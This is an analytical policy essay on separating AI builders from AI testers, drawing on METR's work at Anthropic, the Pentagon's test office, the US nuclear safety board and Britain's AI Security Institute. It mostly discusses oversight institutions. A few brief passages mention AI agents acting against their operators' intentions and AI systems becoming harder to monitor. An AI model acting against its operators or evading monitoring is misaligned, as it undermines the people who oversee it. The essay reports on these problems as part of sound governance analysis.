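A tester can also work inside the builder while answering to someone else. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. The company wanted to close the gap between what it understands about its systems and what evaluators understand. It also wrote that evaluators should own no shares in the company they evaluate.

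METR had already spent some weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data. It took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

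This access revealed information that was not in the company's public documents. Anthropic had published a report on the risks of its models in August and had shown METR a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version stated that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research, while the private version stated that it might have.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR (2026) had been blunter in May, when it wrote that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Evaluators can evidently work closely with a developer and still contradict it in public.

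In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclose that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions freely and had kept the right to tell readers that evidence was missing, but readers still had to take much of its reasoning on trust.

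Cotra, who has worked on one of METR's investigations, argues that if evaluators publish their evidence, outside scientists can judge the quality of their work, and companies will find it harder to get away with choosing friendly evaluators. She shares Blair and Hague's premise that testing is still research. She thinks the science is so young that evaluators should produce new evidence instead of merely verifying companies' claims. She wants companies to publish much more of this evidence themselves, and thinks outside investigations can add to it. Openness would also let outside scientists join the discussion of safety standards. They would probably weigh speed against safety differently, because a catastrophe would harm them too and they gain less than company employees from going faster.

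A state could copy the arrangement by giving the evaluator's staff desks and passes in the public laboratory, while the evaluator paid them and decided their promotions. They would learn what the builders know but have less stake in the launch. However, redactions might be harder to challenge than they were at Anthropic. A ministry would have less reason to cite commercial competition, but it could cite national security, and few members of parliament could judge whether that was justified.

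Such testers would also get to know the builders well, which is why they would be put there. After two years of working alongside them, a tester knows which engineer to ask about a strange result, but she may not want to spoil that engineer's launch. The evaluator could replace her every year, but each new tester would need months to learn what she knew, and the builder might launch a model before then.

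## The parts of a working separation

A tester who works in a public laboratory can be more independent than one in another ministry, provided that her own employer decides her pay and the laboratory cannot withhold her reports. An outsider can learn little about either condition from a separate name or building. Less visible arrangements matter more: the evaluator's legal mandate, chain of command and budget; how its head is appointed and removed; where its staff come from and go next; what it may see of a model; whether it may publish; and what must happen after a bad finding. Two American offices that check what their own government builds have most of these arrangements in law. Both have lost much of their strength since 2025, although Congress repealed none of the relevant provisions.

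### From one team to an independent statutory body

One way to compare arrangements is to find the lowest-ranking official who commands both the builders and the testers. That official can settle a dispute between them in private, so the higher the official's rank, the more people will have heard about the dispute before it is settled.

When one team both builds and tests advanced AI, its leader can decide informally that a strange result does not deserve another week of testing, without anyone else learning that the question was raised. Splitting the team into two units within one body gives the testers their own manager and usually their own written reports. But the body's director still sets both budgets and can lend the testers to the builders when a launch is near.

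If the builders and testers are separate bodies under one minister, each has its own head, staff and accounts. They put their disagreements in letters, which a parliamentary committee can ask to see. But the minister still answers for both bodies and can tell either to drop the matter. If the bodies are in different ministries, their disputes go up to the cabinet. The minister responsible for testing gains little from the launch and may not mind if a report embarrasses a colleague, but he might also drop the report in exchange for support on something he cares about more.

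A statute that sets up an independent body defines its duties and often gives its head a fixed term. The government can change these only through a vote in parliament. A government with a majority can win that vote, but it has to hold it in public. The government that owns the model also usually appoints the body's head and proposes its budget.

The scale does not measure how much the testers know about the systems they test. Each step up makes interference harder, but it also takes the testers further from the builders' daily work, so they know less unless the law gives the evaluator rights that make up for the distance.

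### The Pentagon's weapons testers

The US Department of Defense develops weapons and has an office that judges whether they work. Congress created that office, under a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), in 1983, after rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun called the Sergeant York had failed in tests. The armed services run most of the tests, while DOT&E oversees them and reports the results. On the scale, DOT&E is roughly a separate body under the same minister, but a statute sets its duties.

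Under the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the president appoints the director from civilian life, with the Senate's consent and without regard to party. The president can dismiss the director but must give both houses of Congress the reasons. Operational testing means trying out a weapon in the field under realistic combat conditions, where the Vietnam rifles had failed. Under the U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs*, the director also decides how many copies of a major new weapon the Pentagon has to buy for testing, which makes it harder for a developer to offer one carefully prepared example.

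The director must report to defence leaders and Congress by 31 January each year, and must provide an unclassified version if the report is classified. The same section of the U.S. Code requires the office to have enough staff and money.

These protections did not stop Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth from shrinking the office. His order, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 27 May 2025), limited it to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. He immediately put all its senior executives on leave, ended its contractor support within a week, and abolished every function that he considered redundant or that no statute required. He expected to save more than $300 million a year.

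Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) counted 94 people in the office before the cut, 82 of them civilians. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, counted authorised posts instead and found that civilian posts fell from 126 to 30. The office also cut the number of weapons programmes it oversaw from 265 to 173. In GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the remaining staff said they each had more programmes, sometimes in kinds of warfare they knew little about. They thought weapons had become more likely to reach troops with unrecorded faults.

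Hegseth justified the cuts by writing that the office's extra functions slowed the delivery of weapons. But *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites sources who said that the office's plan to oversee the testing of Golden Dome, President Trump's missile-defence project, had helped to trigger the cuts. If so, the office lost most of its staff partly for doing its job. Both accounts could be true, and outsiders cannot easily weigh them because by May 2026 the Pentagon had produced no analysis to justify the reorganisation. Members of the armed services committees complained about the lack of analysis in a letter to Hegseth that Senator Warren's office (2026) published in August.

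### The board that watches nuclear weapons sites

The Department of Energy is responsible for making America's nuclear weapons and cleaning up the waste. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), outside the department, to advise it on safety at its weapons and cleanup sites. Hastings-Woodhouse used this board as the model for her check on a state AGI project. The U.S. Code's *Establishment* bars the board's five members from working for the department or having a significant financial relationship with it or its contractors. The board cannot fine the department or close a building, and its recommendations are not binding.

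The law makes the recommendations awkward to ignore, however. Under the U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023), the board sends the energy secretary a draft and gives him 30 days to comment. It then publishes the final version, which he must accept or reject in writing within 45 days, or up to 90 if the board agrees. If he rejects any part, the board must repeat or revise its recommendation. He then has 30 days to make a final decision, which he must publish and explain to committees of both houses of Congress. For whatever he accepts, he must write a plan within 90 days and normally finish the work within a year of that. If the board finds an imminent or severe threat, the decision passes to the president, who must also explain it to Congress.

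The secretary can refuse a recommendation, but he has to do so in public unless the subject is classified. The board can also follow up after a refusal. In 2019 it made a recommendation about the Savannah River site in South Carolina, where the department handles tritium, a radioactive gas used in nuclear weapons. After the department rejected it, the board required a yearly report on safety improvements there. By the board's own account, the department and its contractors cooperated fully for most of three decades. This is some evidence that non-binding advice can work for a long time, at least when the people who receive it want to be seen to listen.

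The department now listens to the board much less. Twice a year the board has to tell Congress which of its written requests for information the department has refused. It reported no formal refusals in July 2025 (DNFSB, 2025) or January 2026, but complained of delays in the second report. In July 2026 it listed eight explicit refusals and called its problems with access "the most significant in its history" (DNFSB, 2026). The department had shut the board's staff out of a regular safety call between nuclear sites and withheld schedules of hazardous experiments in Nevada. The board could not carry out some reviews, including one of the electrical testers that workers use to keep stray current away from nuclear explosives. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reports that the board still lacked full access to the Nevada site in late November.

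The board also lacks the three members it needs for a quorum. Patricia Lee became its only member when the acting chairman, Thomas Summers, left in October 2025, as Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025) reported. The department has blamed the lack of a quorum for its failure to answer some requests. The DNFSB replies that the department's legal duty to cooperate does not depend on how many members the board has.

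### Mandate and chain of command

A legal mandate fixes what the evaluator must test, but it protects only the functions it names. Hegseth could quickly abolish DOT&E's non-statutory functions because Congress had never required them. If a minister sets up an AI evaluator without legislation, none of its functions have that protection.

A builder can also escape a mandate by choosing the right label for a project. GAO recorded a concern that the armed services might be using a fast route for prototypes to avoid operational testing. In February 2026, only 15 of about 110 projects on that route were on DOT&E's list. Similarly, an AI law that covers models "released to the public" would miss one that a ministry calls a pilot and gives to forty hospitals. In 2019 Congress closed a gap like this for the nuclear board by giving it access to sites regardless of the hazard category the department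 had assigned them. A mandate is weak if the builder decides which models it covers, and anyone can check this by reading the mandate.

A good mandate also forbids the testing body from giving developers some kinds of help. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to estimate the risks of advanced AI. It warns that an organisation should not provide services to developers and later audit them. It recommends building independent capacity for evaluation and verification, and suggests drawing on Independent Verification and Validation, an engineering practice in which a separate organisation checks whether a system meets its specification and does what its users need. Engineers usually want that organisation to be independent in three ways: its staff did not help build the system, the builder's managers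 do not direct them, and the builder does not control their funding.

The workshop was mainly about companies, but its warning also applies to an evaluator that trains no models but advises the public laboratory on how to pass the evaluation. Some participants preferred to have the developer estimate the risk first and outside evaluators challenge that estimate with their own information. However, evaluators who start from the developer's estimate may find it hard to think of dangers the developer left out.

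The chain of command determines who can give the evaluator orders or read its drafts. DOT&E's director reports directly to the defence secretary and to Congress, so the officials in charge of buying weapons cannot block a report. The evaluator's rank also matters, because the head of a national AI laboratory may be slow to answer a junior tester. According to GAO, DOT&E's senior executives had put the office on a more equal footing with the military leaders of weapons programmes, and the 2025 order left it with at most one such executive. An outsider can check the chain of command by finding the lowest official on the organisation chart who oversees both the builder and the evaluator, and by asking whether the evaluator's head needs permission to speak to parliament.

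### Money, appointments and staff

The president's budget must show DOT&E's spending separately, so that Congress can see any proposed cut. The nuclear board must send Congress a letter each year certifying that the president's request is enough for the board's work, but the law does not provide for a letter stating that the request is too small.

A budget total can mislead if the workload grows, so it helps to compare the two. DOT&E had about two weapons programmes for each authorised civilian post before the cut and almost six afterwards. Anyone could calculate the same ratio for an AI evaluator, using the number of models it tests for each post. Congress has tried to repair DOT&E's budget, and the defence act for 2026 obliges the secretary to request enough money for the office, but "enough" is hard to enforce. A fixed share of state spending on building models would be easier to check,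 but it would give the evaluator a reason to want that spending to grow.

Evaluators can lose access to the data or computers they need even when their budget is intact. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit, managed the Pentagon's test data. When Hegseth ended contractor support, DOT&E's staff lost access to the central collection of that data for about two months. An AI evaluator that runs its tests on the public laboratory's computers could be interrupted in the same way.

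A president who wants less oversight can leave seats empty, as the nuclear board shows, though debates about independence tend to focus on dismissal. To prevent this, the law gives the president 180 days after a member's term ends to nominate someone or explain the delay to a Senate committee, and requires further explanations if no nomination follows. But it sets no penalty for a poor explanation. A member may stay on after a term ends only if leaving would cost the board its quorum. The board had already lost its quorum when Summers's term ended, so he could not stay under this rule.

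Another provision lets the chair act without a quorum for at most one year, but new recommendations need a second member's agreement. The year ran out by October 2026, and Lee is the only member. The board therefore probably can't use its main power until the Senate confirms new members. A simpler rule letting every member stay until a successor arrives would have avoided this.

Protection against dismissal is becoming less reliable in the United States. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) warns that recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Trump v. Slaughter* on the president's power to dismiss commissioners, will erode neutral technical oversight by independent agencies. The memo instead proposes private auditors, with a federal clearinghouse to accredit them and assign them to developers so that no developer can pick its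 own. This is sensible for companies, but when the government is the developer, the clearinghouse and the laboratory would both answer to the president.

Rules on staff movement are harder to judge, because neither American case is a good test of them. The nuclear board bans its members from having financial ties, and an evaluator needs a similar rule for the people who run its tests. Hegseth chose the navy's deputy for testing to lead DOT&E. His career had been in testing rather than in a weapons programme, but the office judges the navy's weapons among others. The same order immediately sent back all the civilians the armed services had lent to the office. A public AI laboratory could similarly recall its engineers from an evaluator, perhaps in the month before a launch. Evaluators could guard against this by borrowing people only for fixed periods, and by requiring a longer wait for staff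 moving to the builder than for those coming from it. Outsiders need a public record of where senior testers worked before and where they went next, but few evaluators are likely to volunteer one.

### Access, publication and the answer to a bad finding

A right of access has to cover more than the finished product. Under the U.S. Code, the nuclear board reviews the design of a new site before construction begins, and in December 2025 GAO advised the Pentagon to involve testers when it first plans how to acquire a weapon. For AI, this would mean access starting with the plan for a training run. Just as DOT&E has a say over the number of test weapons, the AI evaluator, not the builder, should decide how many attempts and how much computing time a test needs.

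The law requires the energy secretary to give the nuclear board "prompt and unfettered access", which is about as strong as legal wording gets. The department has got round this by answering requests late, so the board now counts long-overdue requests as refusals. The department has also blacked out passages in reports because they concerned sites outside the board's remit, and withheld documents as "pre-decisional", meaning that officials had not yet made up their minds. That label would cover almost everything worth knowing about an AI model before its launch. The department's reason for withholding these documents is weaker than it sounds, because the law already forbids the board to publish protected material about internal deliberations. Restrictions on publication can protect confidential material, so confidentiality is a poor reason to keep an evaluator from reading it.

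The board's twice-yearly list of refusals is the best outside check in either case. The number of refusals listed rose from zero to eight in a year, and a general reader could understand the list. An AI evaluator could publish a similar list, with the dates of each request and reply. It should include the requests the builder granted, because a list with no refusals could mean either that the builder granted every request or that the evaluator stopped asking.

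The law requires DOT&E's director to submit an unclassified report to Congress, which is slightly different from requiring the office to keep it on a public website. By 31 July 2026 all the unclassified annual reports had disappeared from the office's site. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) describes the end of public reporting, and the watchdog group POGO (2026) now keeps copies of the old reports. The nuclear board has stopped posting its inspectors' weekly reports while it and the Energy Department review what is sensitive (Exchange Monitor, *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*). In both cases the public now learns less about safety at the department that the testers are supposed to check.

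Even where some secrecy is unavoidable, an evaluator can still share part of what it finds. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe favoured sharing general findings widely and keeping the details for trusted technical bodies. This could work for a public builder if the evaluator decided which version each audience received. The builder could have, say, ten days to object to a passage on security grounds. A parliamentary committee would then get the full text, and everyone else would get a version that showed where the gaps were. A fixed publication date helps outsiders most, because they know that something has gone wrong if the report is late.

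The nuclear board's procedure for following up a bad finding is a good model in one respect, because it requires a named person to answer in writing by a deadline. But it is far too slow for AI, since a model might have had several successors by the time the work is finished. If the secretary first rejects a recommendation and then accepts it, the steps can take 30 + 45 + 30 + 90 + 365 = 560 days from the draft to the finished work, without any extensions.

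The department also faces no automatic consequence when it misses a deadline. In the first half of 2026 it responded to three of the board's reporting requirements and delivered none of the work it owed under earlier plans. The rule would be much stronger if failing to respond delayed the builder's launches. For example, the law could bar a public laboratory from launching a model until the minister had published an answer to each serious finding. The minister could still reject the finding and allow the launch the next day. An evaluator might abuse this by raising trivial findings, so the law would have to define a serious one. But the evaluator would have little power to block a launch, because the minister could end the delay by publishing an answer.

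### When builder and tester have the same head of government

DOT&E is inside the department it checks, and the nuclear board is outside. Both became much weaker within about a year under the same president. This suggests that an evaluator's position on the scale protects it less than one might expect once the common superior is the head of government. These are only two cases from one administration, and both offices had worked for decades before it. The same rules might have lasted longer under leaders who felt bound by custom.

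In both cases, the government weakened the evaluator without needing to change its mandate. It cut staff, left seats empty, delayed answers and took part in restricting what the public could read, all of which an executive can do without a vote. The most valuable parts of a separation are therefore those that keep working when the head of government does nothing or would prefer that they stopped: members who stay until someone replaces them, computers and data that the builder does not control, reports that go to the legislature on a fixed date, and a rule that a launch must wait for a written answer. A direct line to the legislature is the next most valuable. The public learned of both offices' decline through it, but it has not reversed that decline, and Congress's own law on DOT&E's budget had not restored the office by the summer of 2026. We can learn less from these cases about protection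 from dismissal, since the government weakened both offices without dismissing a confirmed director or board member.

| Part | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Legal mandate | A model goes into use under a label, such as "pilot", that the law does not cover |
| Chain of command | The builder's superior can change or delay a report before the legislature sees it |
| Budget | Each tester has more models to test than a year earlier |
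| Appointment and dismissal | Seats stay empty, or an acting head serves for many months |
| Movement of staff | Testers join the builder soon after judging its model |
| Model access | Replies come late, incomplete or not at all, or nobody keeps a list of them |
| Right to publish | A report misses its date or disappears from the website |
| After a bad finding | The deadline passes without a written answer, and the launch goes ahead |

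## Britain: one taskforce divided in two

Until November 2023, a single British taskforce was supposed both to build up British AI and to make AI safer. The government then divided the two jobs without passing a law. The taskforce's testers became what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI), while the work of promoting British AI stayed with the science department and later grew into an investment fund. Ministers don't seem to have divided the jobs because of a conflict of interest, and in December 2026 one minister is still responsible for both.

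### A taskforce with two aims

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models, such as the language models behind chatbots, are AI systems that are trained on huge amounts of data and can be used for many tasks. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the money would build "sovereign" capabilities for public services and help make Britain a leader in AI safety. The Taskforce would spend it on infrastructure for foundation models and on buying AI for public services. The first pilots were expected within six months.

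Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, saw the two aims as one. She argued that the greatest capability Britain could develop was making such systems safe and reliable, because businesses and the public would then trust them enough to use them. Treating the aims as one works better when a test finds a fault that engineers can fix than when it suggests that a hospital should not use the model at all.

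In June the government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the Taskforce. The government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, still described the job as building leadership in both "AI safety and development". Hogarth agreed to measures against conflicts of interest, including selling his holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. The government evidently saw that a man with shares in AI companies might judge their products poorly, but it did not apply the same reasoning to the Taskforce, which was supposed to judge the risks of AI while helping Britain to develop it.

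Over the summer the Taskforce became mostly a safety team. In September it changed its name to the Frontier AI Taskforce, and its first progress report described its mission as building a research team to evaluate risks. When Hogarth arrived, the science department's only researcher with experience of frontier AI had three years of it. Eleven weeks later, the Taskforce reported that its researchers had more than 50 years of experience between them (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). BusinessCloud reported that in the coming months the Taskforce would build up the other two parts of its mission, which were finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening Britain's capabilities.

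### The division of November 2023

In November the government turned the Taskforce into AISI, which kept the research and evaluations. The Taskforce's other two parts stayed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) "as policy functions", according to AISI's founding paper.

The testers also got credit for the £100 million. In April, this money was for infrastructure and procurement, with safety as one of several aims, but the founding paper cited all of it as proof that Britain was providing more funding for AI safety than any other country.

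The founding paper gives no reason for dividing the Taskforce. It argues for independence from commercial pressures, which is a reason to keep testers away from companies. Hogarth made a similar argument in the first progress report, where he wanted a "neutral third party" to develop the tests. The second report, which the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published a few days before the institute opened, calls for independent assessment of new models and welcomes the institute as a longer-term home for the work, but does not explain why the rest of the mission should go elsewhere. When Peter Kyle, a later technology secretary, made a statement to Parliament about the AI Security Institute in February 2025, he explained only its new name. No minister seems to have told Parliament that testers should be kept apart from officials who promote British AI.

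The government probably split the Taskforce for practical reasons. It was about to host a summit on AI safety, so the Taskforce had hired people who could test models and had hardly begun the rest of its work. In the second report, Hogarth called recruitment his hardest problem. He could not match companies' pay, so he offered researchers a mission in the public interest, and a body devoted to safety probably made that offer more attractive. Blair and Hague had proposed the opposite approach that summer, with research and regulation close together in a laboratory called Sentinel.

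The missing reason leaves later ministers free to undo the division. If Donelan had written that people who promote AI should not supervise people who test it, an MP could quote her against any minister who brought the two groups closer together.

### The builder side becomes a fund

In 2025 the government gave the policy function its own organisation, the Sovereign AI Unit, which it had proposed in its AI Opportunities Action Plan that January. The OECD's *UK Sovereign AI Unit* (2026) lists the unit's tasks as investing in computing infrastructure, supporting datasets, backing the development of frontier models and helping companies that build applications. These tasks make it a builder body, though it funds others to do the building.

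On 14 February 2025, the UK government used the same press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, to rename the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) and to announce the Sovereign AI Unit's agreement to work with Anthropic on public services and scientific research. In the release, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he looked forward to exploring how Claude could help government agencies and promised to keep working with AISI on evaluating AI.

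Anthropic was therefore both a partner of the British government's builder body and a developer that worked with its evaluator body. The unit has since made a similar agreement with OpenAI. These two companies' models are the ones AISI most needs to test, so a damaging report could embarrass the unit even though it has no financial stake in either company. There is no public evidence that the agreements have led AISI to soften a report.

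The unit began investing in April 2026, with up to £500 million. Its chair, James Wise, remains a partner at the venture capital firm Balderton, according to TechRound, a trade publication. Unlike Hogarth, Wise does not judge the safety of models, so his outside interests are less of a threat to testing. They matter more for decisions about which companies get public money.

By then the unit had already provided computing time for MACE, a University of Cambridge model for studying materials, and £8 million for OpenBind, a consortium that is assembling data for drug discovery. Its later investments include:

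- a start-up that is redesigning AI chips, announced in the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026) in August
- Fractile, a chip company in Bristol and London, which the state-owned British Business Bank also backed, as the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) announced in November
- Agon, which makes autonomous defence systems, announced later that month in the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026)

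None of these recipients appears to train general-purpose frontier models, and the UK Sovereign AI Fund could not easily pay for one. Its website lists its usual investment as £1 million to £10 million in one place and up to £20 million in another, a small fraction of what a frontier model costs. So for now, AISI is unlikely to have to test a frontier model that the British state part-owns.

Agon is a possible exception. AISI's founding paper covers specialised AI with a high potential for harm as well as general-purpose models, so a military system might qualify. AISI would then be testing the product of a company that the government had just announced it was backing.

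The builder side is also growing. In September 2026 the government had a £1.1 billion plan for AI sovereignty (SC Media UK, *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan*). On 2 December the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, named the first two winners of a separate scheme that backs British companies to develop advanced AI (Cabinet Office, *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*, 2026).

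### One department and one minister

Until July 2026 the builders and testers both belonged to DSIT. The department's most senior civil servant was responsible for the Taskforce's spending from the start, and its ministers answered to Parliament for it. Hogarth, the Taskforce's chair, could bypass them because he reported to the prime minister as well as to the technology secretary.

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister that month, broke up DSIT in his first week. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) describes technology policy as scattered across government. Science went to the business department, and online safety went to the culture department. The breakup was an easy opportunity to put AISI under a different minister from the people who promote AI, but AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and AISI all moved to the Cabinet Office, which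 supports the prime minister and coordinates the other departments. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) gives an odd reason for moving an evaluator, namely the need to speed up the civil service's use of AI.

That document does not list the Sovereign AI Unit, but the Cabinet Office has since announced the unit's investments. Narayan's name was on the August announcement, and he also speaks for AISI. In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he praised AISI's scientists and mentioned that Burnham had given him a seat at the cabinet table. Narayan would therefore decide whether a dispute between the two bodies went any higher.

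On the scale of separation, this is at best two bodies under one minister. They may be less separate than that, since AISI is part of a department and is not a legal entity of its own. At the end of November, four months after Burnham announced the break-up of DSIT, AISI's website still described it as a research organisation within that department.

Narayan has talked about both jobs together. In a parliamentary answer in March, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), he described AISI as working with companies, and with security experts to ensure that AI "delivers on its potential for UK growth". In a September statement, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), he said he wanted Britain to be a country that develops the most advanced AI. He also told Parliament in that statement about incidents over the summer in which AI agents had done things their operators did not intend,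 including one that AISI itself had reported. He can sincerely support both jobs, but a tester who read the March answer could reasonably conclude that helping the economy was part of hers.

In November Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) gives the committee's purpose as unlocking the opportunities of AI while managing it safely. Biber predicted that splitting an agency would create a need for a coordinator, who would then face the original conflict, and this committee fits his description well. It should at least bring serious disagreements to the prime minister's attention, although the public may not hear of them.

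### Law, money and computers

No Act of Parliament created AISI or protects it. This helped at first, because the government could open the institute within days of announcing it. But it also means that a minister can change what the institute tests simply by announcing the change.

Kyle came close to dropping an area of testing when he renamed AISI. The founding paper had listed four areas for early evaluations, one of which was the effect of AI on society, including biased answers and harm to democracy. According to the February 2025 press release, AISI would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle insisted that its work would not change and told Parliament that the new name reflected the priorities the team had always had, which is hard to reconcile with the founding paper. He may have been right about what the staff were doing by 2025, but he could have dropped a whole area of testing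 without a vote.

AISI's budget has grown along with its work but is weakly protected. In the institute's founding paper, the government promised to repeat the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it still needed the money. That government lost office in 2024. In November 2026, the Prime Minister's Office announced that the latest Budget had provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. It did not give AISI's share, so outsiders can compare the Sovereign AI Unit's fund only with the whole package, not with the cost of testing.

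Staff numbers are more encouraging. *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024) reported 23 technical researchers in February 2024. The AI Security Institute (AISI) had more than 30 by that spring and over a hundred technical experts by October 2026, according to Narayan. The Pentagon's testing office lost most of its staff even though a statute required it to have enough. AISI has no such statute but has grown steadily, and so far ministers of both main parties have wanted it to succeed.

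Computing power is the clearest example of a resource both sides use. The Taskforce helped to set up the AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers that includes Isambard-AI in Bristol, and the founding paper promised AISI priority access to it. The Sovereign AI Unit now invites researchers and companies to apply for time on the same resource, and its fund offers start-ups up to a million GPU hours, enough to run 1,000 AI chips for about six weeks.

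If AISI needs those chips to test a new model in the same six weeks, it should get them first, because a 2023 policy paper gives it priority. But the paper does not name anyone to enforce that priority, and the minister who would hear AISI's complaint also wants the start-ups to do well. A published schedule of who got the machines, and when, would let outsiders check whether the testers come first.

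### A letter the prime minister wanted to publish

AISI often publishes discouraging results, including its 2026 findings that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor. But no law gives it a right to publish or sets a deadline for it to report. The founding paper promised only to share findings "as appropriate", which allows secrecy about weapons but also other kinds of secrecy.

On 29 November 2026, AISI's two directors warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that current safety methods had "significant limitations". They wrote that there was no reliable proof the methods would work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). AISI published the letter the next day at Burnham's request.

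This is good evidence that AISI's leaders can tell a prime minister something alarming, but weaker evidence that they can tell the public. Burnham used the letter to support a policy he announced the same afternoon, an international agreement on AI safety that he hopes to reach while Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The warning also concerned the whole industry, so it did not harm any British project.

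A harder test would be a letter about an AI system the Cabinet Office had just installed across the civil service. Burnham might publish that one too, but he could also withhold it, and Parliament would not know it existed. If AISI had to send Parliament a list of its letters to ministers twice a year, even without their contents, MPs would at least know which letters to ask for.

### People who work on both sides

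When the Sovereign AI Unit launched its fund, TechRound reported that staff from AISI and DSIT were involved. It named four people but did not make clear which body each came from or what they did. No official source seems to confirm that any AISI staff worked for the unit, so the report justifies little more than asking the government. It would be harmless for AISI staff to spend a few weeks advising on which start-ups understand security. It would be a bigger problem if a tester spent a year choosing investments and then returned to AISI, especially if AISI later tested a product from one of the chosen companies.

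Official documents do show an overlap in leadership. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. In the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), Narayan thanked her for building up AISI and for establishing AI Growth Zones, areas where the government encourages companies to build data centres. She has since become vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to a new AI Taskforce.

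This second taskforce belongs to the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Its job is to run the government's overall AI strategy and use AI to help growth and public services. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported that Ollie Ilott heads it. He also directed the original Taskforce in 2023, when it was mostly hiring safety researchers.

One argument for keeping builders and testers together is that the officials who plan Britain's AI strategy include two who know a great deal about the dangers and can raise a concern before ministers commit themselves. Nothing public suggests that Leung ever toned down a finding. But a person with both jobs has to weigh them against each other in private, and a future holder might do so less scrupulously. The simplest remedy would be to let AISI's leaders advise on growth policy without being responsible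 for its success.

### Proposals for a British regulator

Labour won the 2024 election with a promise of "binding regulation" for the few companies developing the most powerful models. Kyle had gone further that February with a plan for a statutory code that would oblige companies to share their test results, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*. The new government repeated that it wanted to place requirements on these developers in the King's Speech, its yearly list of planned laws.

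A year later the government was less committed to the promise. In July 2025 an MP asked whether it would give the AI Security Institute statutory powers. Feryal Clark, a technology minister, replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use, which means a medical regulator, for example, would deal with AI in medicine. She did not address how to regulate the development of a model that had no particular use yet.

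*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) addresses that gap by proposing a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI development. The regulator would work from broad principles, which suits a technology that changes faster than Parliament can amend detailed rules. Broad principles would also give its officials more discretion, so it would matter more who could dismiss them.

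The government has not taken up the idea. The King's Speech in May 2026 again contained no AI bill (Jones 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*). In September more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence proposed by the MP Alex Sobel. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). In October the journalist Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described AISI as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew louder.

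Ministers have since moved slightly towards regulation. Narayan promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary", and the Cabinet Office is considering adding rules on reporting serious AI incidents and near misses to the existing Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In November Burnham called for independent experts to be able to check how developers manage risks. But he offered companies AISI's help with evaluations without requiring them to accept it. As of early December 2026, AISI still has no statutory powers, and the government has announced no bill to create a regulator for frontier AI.

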